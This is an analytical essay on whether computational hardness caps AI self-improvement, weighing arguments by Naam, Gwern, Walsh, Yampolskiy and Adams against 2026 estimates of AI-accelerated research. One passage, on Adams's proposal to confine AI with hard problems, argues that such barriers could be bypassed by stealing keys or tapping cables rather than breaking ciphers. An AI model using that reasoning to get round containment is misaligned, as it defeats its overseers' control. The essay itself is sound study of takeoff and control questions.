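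### Four versions of the argument

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first published in 2014, Naam wrote that he fully believed people could build digital minds. But he thought a "hard takeoff", in which AIs design ever smarter successors in less and less time, was almost certainly wrong, because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Even for the fastest approximate methods of modelling molecules, the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the problem's size. If designing minds is similar, he calculated, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19 percent, and all the gains together would never more than double the first AI's intelligence.

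The same figures follow from a simple model in which designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work and a designer of intelligence N does N units a month. A team with an intelligence of 1 needs four months to design an AI with an intelligence of 2. In another four months, that AI does 8 units of work, enough to design a successor with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.8. If each later generation also gets four months, intelligence approaches 4 but never exceeds it, because a designer with an intelligence of 4 does 16 units in that time, just enough to design another mind with an intelligence of 4.

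The limit depends on every generation starting from scratch with the same time and equipment. Gwern objects that an AI could simply copy itself, and that it could also get more computers. If each generation keeps the existing design and only has to do the extra work, the limit disappears:

| Generation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from scratch | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4 |
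| Improves the existing design | 2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 8.6 | None |

The second row still doesn't show a takeoff, since each generation adds a similar amount, so Naam is partly right. But nobody knows whether the difficulty grows like N², or what "40 percent more intelligent" would mean. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses chess ratings, which are logarithms of the odds of winning, to illustrate the second problem. The same progress in chess programs looks linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations by multiplying probabilities that nobody knows well.

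Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth. One of his reasons was that even exponential progress can't keep up with algorithms whose running time grows faster than exponentially. For example, a program that tries every order of visiting a set of cities needs about 21 times as much computing power for 21 cities as for 20. If computing power doubles every two years, it takes about nine years to grow enough to add the 21st city, and about 13 to add the 101st. Walsh conceded that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases, which heuristics often avoid. But he thought heuristics also had fundamental limits, and that there were some kinds of problem a superhuman machine could not solve even approximately.

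In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) repeats his earlier argument that if P ≠ NP, some kinds of problem will only ever have approximate solutions, and better ones will come from more hardware, "not higher intelligence". He counters that a machine doesn't have to solve impossible problems to be superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. He adds that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. This is correct but gives little reason to expect fast progress, because the sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20.

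In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026), who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues that the whole debate should be based on hardness. Nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", he says, because it has no technical definition. Hardness has one, and results about it apply to every solver, however clever. He argues that machines, like people, face hard problems on all sides, and that anyone who wants to confine an AI should build the obstacles out of hard problems, as cryptographers do.

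### What more computing power buys

The table shows the arithmetic behind these arguments for a machine that can solve instances up to size 100. It lists the largest size the machine could solve with more computing power.

| Steps needed | Now | 1,000 times the power | 1,000,000 times the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 100 | about 3,160 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.3ⁿ | 100 | 126 | 153 |
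| 2ⁿ | 100 | 110 | 120 |

More computing power multiplies the size of problem that a polynomial algorithm can solve in a given time, but only adds to the size that an exponential algorithm can solve. If an algorithm takes bⁿ steps on a problem of size n, a thousandfold increase in computing power adds log 1,000 ÷ log b to the size it can solve, which is about 10 for 2ⁿ and 26 for 1.3ⁿ.

However, a better algorithm can achieve far more than a faster computer. In 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a machine can solve instances of size 100 with an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps, or size 264 with one that takes 1.3ⁿ. To reach size 264 with the 2ⁿ algorithm, the machine would need to be about 2 × 10⁴⁹ times faster. Theorists have made roughly the improvement from 2ⁿ to 1.3ⁿ for SAT with three alternatives per rule. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps, and the best method with a proven guarantee before October 2026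 took about 1.31ⁿ.

This counts against Yampolskiy's claim that only hardware can improve the solutions to such problems. The agent that worked on job-shop scheduling also found much better schedules by changing its method. We'd expect a more intelligent machine to discover better methods.

### Gwern's objections

Gwern fills in the steps that would turn hardness into a forecast. Slightly condensed, they are:

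1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to do are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Agents can do such tasks only for small instances.
3. So the best agent will manage only slightly larger instances than the others.
4. Managing slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So superhuman AI will make little difference.

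Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers every premise doubtful or false.

The worst cases may never occur in practice. Gwern cites a planning program that turned a standard test problem about satellites into a SAT formula with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. The program solved it in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a guess. If formulas like this took 2ⁿ steps to solve, where n is the number of variables, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

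An approximate answer may also be good enough, as with the world tour described earlier. But the best possible answer sets a limit of its own, and no machine could shorten that tour by more than 0.0474 percent. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about checkers, where nobody can improve on perfect play. Existing programs leave so little room for improvement on these tasks that hardness hardly matters.

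Gwern also points to constant factors. A large speed advantage doesn't help much with larger instances of an exponential problem, as the table shows, but it matters a great deal for instances of the same size. A machine that worked a thousand times faster than a team of engineers could finish their three-year project in about a day, if it could do the project and didn't have to wait for anything. Walsh warns that speed alone isn't intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. That fairly answers anyone who expects speed to supply a missing ability, but the ceiling argument already grants that machines have human abilities.

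Sometimes an agent can avoid the hard problem. Gwern cites an idea about the weather, attributed to John von Neumann, that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Small errors in a weather forecast grow quickly. If they doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A farmer who wants to know whether it will rain in two months can build a greenhouse instead. This doesn't help someone who needs the forecast itself, such as the organiser of an outdoor concert who has to choose a date now.

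Finally, small advantages can have large effects in competition. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Even a player who wins only 55 percent of games, with no draws, would win about 82 percent of 100-game matches and 99.9 percent of 1,000-game matches. The effect requires many contests, or one long contest in which the advantages add up. It also requires a rival, so it doesn't help with guessing an encryption key.

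Brains are also some evidence that improvements with diminishing returns can still have huge consequences. Gwern notes that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't obviously 11 times as clever, and that people have 113 times as many as a cat. Yet people have reshaped the planet and gone to the moon. They managed this partly because they inherit knowledge from earlier generations, but machines can share knowledge too.

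The argument also leaves out how many machines there could be. Producing a Go champion takes millions of children who try the game and at least 15 years of training, while anyone with AlphaZero's files can copy it to another computer. Millions of machines no better than a good engineer would change the economy a great deal, even if they solved no larger instances of NP-hard problems.

### Where the ceiling holds

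The argument that hardness limits machines is strongest when a task needs an exact answer, the instances are hard and nobody can substitute an easier task. Decrypting a message without the key is the clearest example if the cipher's hardness assumption is true, because the cipher's designers chose the instances to be hard. A superhuman machine might also be unable to prove the result of perfect play in Go on the full board, or to prove that a large random formula just above the satisfiability threshold has no solution. Hardness theorems don't rule out such proofs, because they describe how difficulty grows with problem size, but all known methods fall far short.

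Other limits have little to do with NP-hardness. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would lose a game if its opponent had a big enough head start, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents. A machine could be far better than people at learning from experiments, overcoming a disadvantage and making predictions, and still be bad at some of these tasks.

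This partly supports Adams, but not his picture of machines boxed in on all sides. He illustrates hardness with NP-complete problems such as finding the shortest route, whose natural instances are often easy. Ciphers are a better example of a barrier, but only if the AI can't get round them. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency got at secret messages without breaking the mathematics, including intercepting computers in the post to add bugs, tapping private cables and stealing keys. The difficulty of factoring was often one of the least important parts of a system's security. In a comment on *10 quick takes about AGI*, the post's author grants that some ciphers will probably resist even a superintelligence but doubts that this limits it much in practice, since someone who can't break into a bitcoin wallet may have other ways to get what they want.

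### Which step of AI research would have to be hard

For hardness to slow self-improvement, it would have to affect a step that AI researchers can't skip. Some of their tasks are formally hard. Finding the weights that best fit a neural network to its training examples is NP-hard, even for some tiny networks. Yet companies routinely train networks with hundreds of billions of weights, because they need weights that work well rather than the best ones. Laying out components on a chip is also NP-hard, and engineers manage with heuristics.

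The remaining candidate is the search for better ideas, such as a new network design or training method. Nobody has defined this search as a mathematical problem, so no theorem establishes how hard it is. The ceiling argument would work here only if good ideas became exponentially harder to find as models improved; if approximate solutions, such as a design slightly worse than the best, were useless; and if more capable models could not make the search easier, for instance by finding patterns in which ideas work.

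Experiments are a more obvious obstacle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90 percent to experiments. If a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and half on waiting for experiments, an AI that does the thinking and programming instantly only doubles the project's speed. A better researcher might need fewer experiments, but it is unclear how many fewer.

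Some parts of the work also have limited room for improvement. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a piece of software already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, so no improvement to that software can more than double its speed. And if two processes each account for half the cost of training, making one of them free only halves the total. AI could therefore cause a spurt of progress that ends when the parts it can't improve make up most of the cost.

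Each round of improvement also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses an old example in which AI designs faster chips, and each doubling of speed halves the time until the next one. If the first doubling takes two years and the second takes one, infinitely many would fit into four years. That can't happen if every round takes at least some minimum time. But with a minimum of one month, there would be five doublings in just under four years and then one every month, or about a 4,000-fold increase each year until some other limit applied. A minimum time per round therefore doesn't necessarily prevent very large improvements.

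### Measurements of AI-assisted research

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more people or computers. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. The acceleration sustains itself if

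(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is 1 if both triple each year, as assumed here. With a value of 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For progress to keep its pace without more people and computers, each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. A rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9 percent, which makes the product of the three figures about 0.6, below the required 1. On these figures, AI speeds up research, but progress would slow down again if companies stopped adding people and computers.

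The margin between the estimated 9 percent and the 15 percent threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list Ho's 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year when every stage of training is included. Putting that into the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so the estimated 9 percent would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the model assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

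Estimates of AI's contribution also vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a figure of about four with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the amount of research behind a line of code varies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for research. They want randomised trials of how much an increase in capability adds to productivity, and more evidence of how well AI does on real training problems.

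In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd likewise concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. METR's later estimate, from November, that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled suggests a stronger effect, but the pace won't necessarily keep rising.

This doesn't look like clear evidence of exponential hardness, because the pattern depends on how progress is measured. If better algorithms were exponentially hard to find, each tripling of research effort would add a fixed amount to efficiency. In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, tripling effort instead triples efficiency. But when the same improvement is measured on the capabilities index, each tripling of effort adds about 7 points, which is the pattern we would expect from exponential hardness. We can't decide between these descriptions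 without knowing which scale better reflects what the models can do.

Better measurements might not settle the long-run question either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion. A loop that is too weak to cause an explosion today may become strong enough later, and a strong one may run into a limit.

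Progress could also accelerate in some kinds of work and not in others. AI is likely to help most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, so those could improve much faster than abilities that matter more to the wider economy. For this reason, Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research wouldn't be enough to produce superintelligence in every field.
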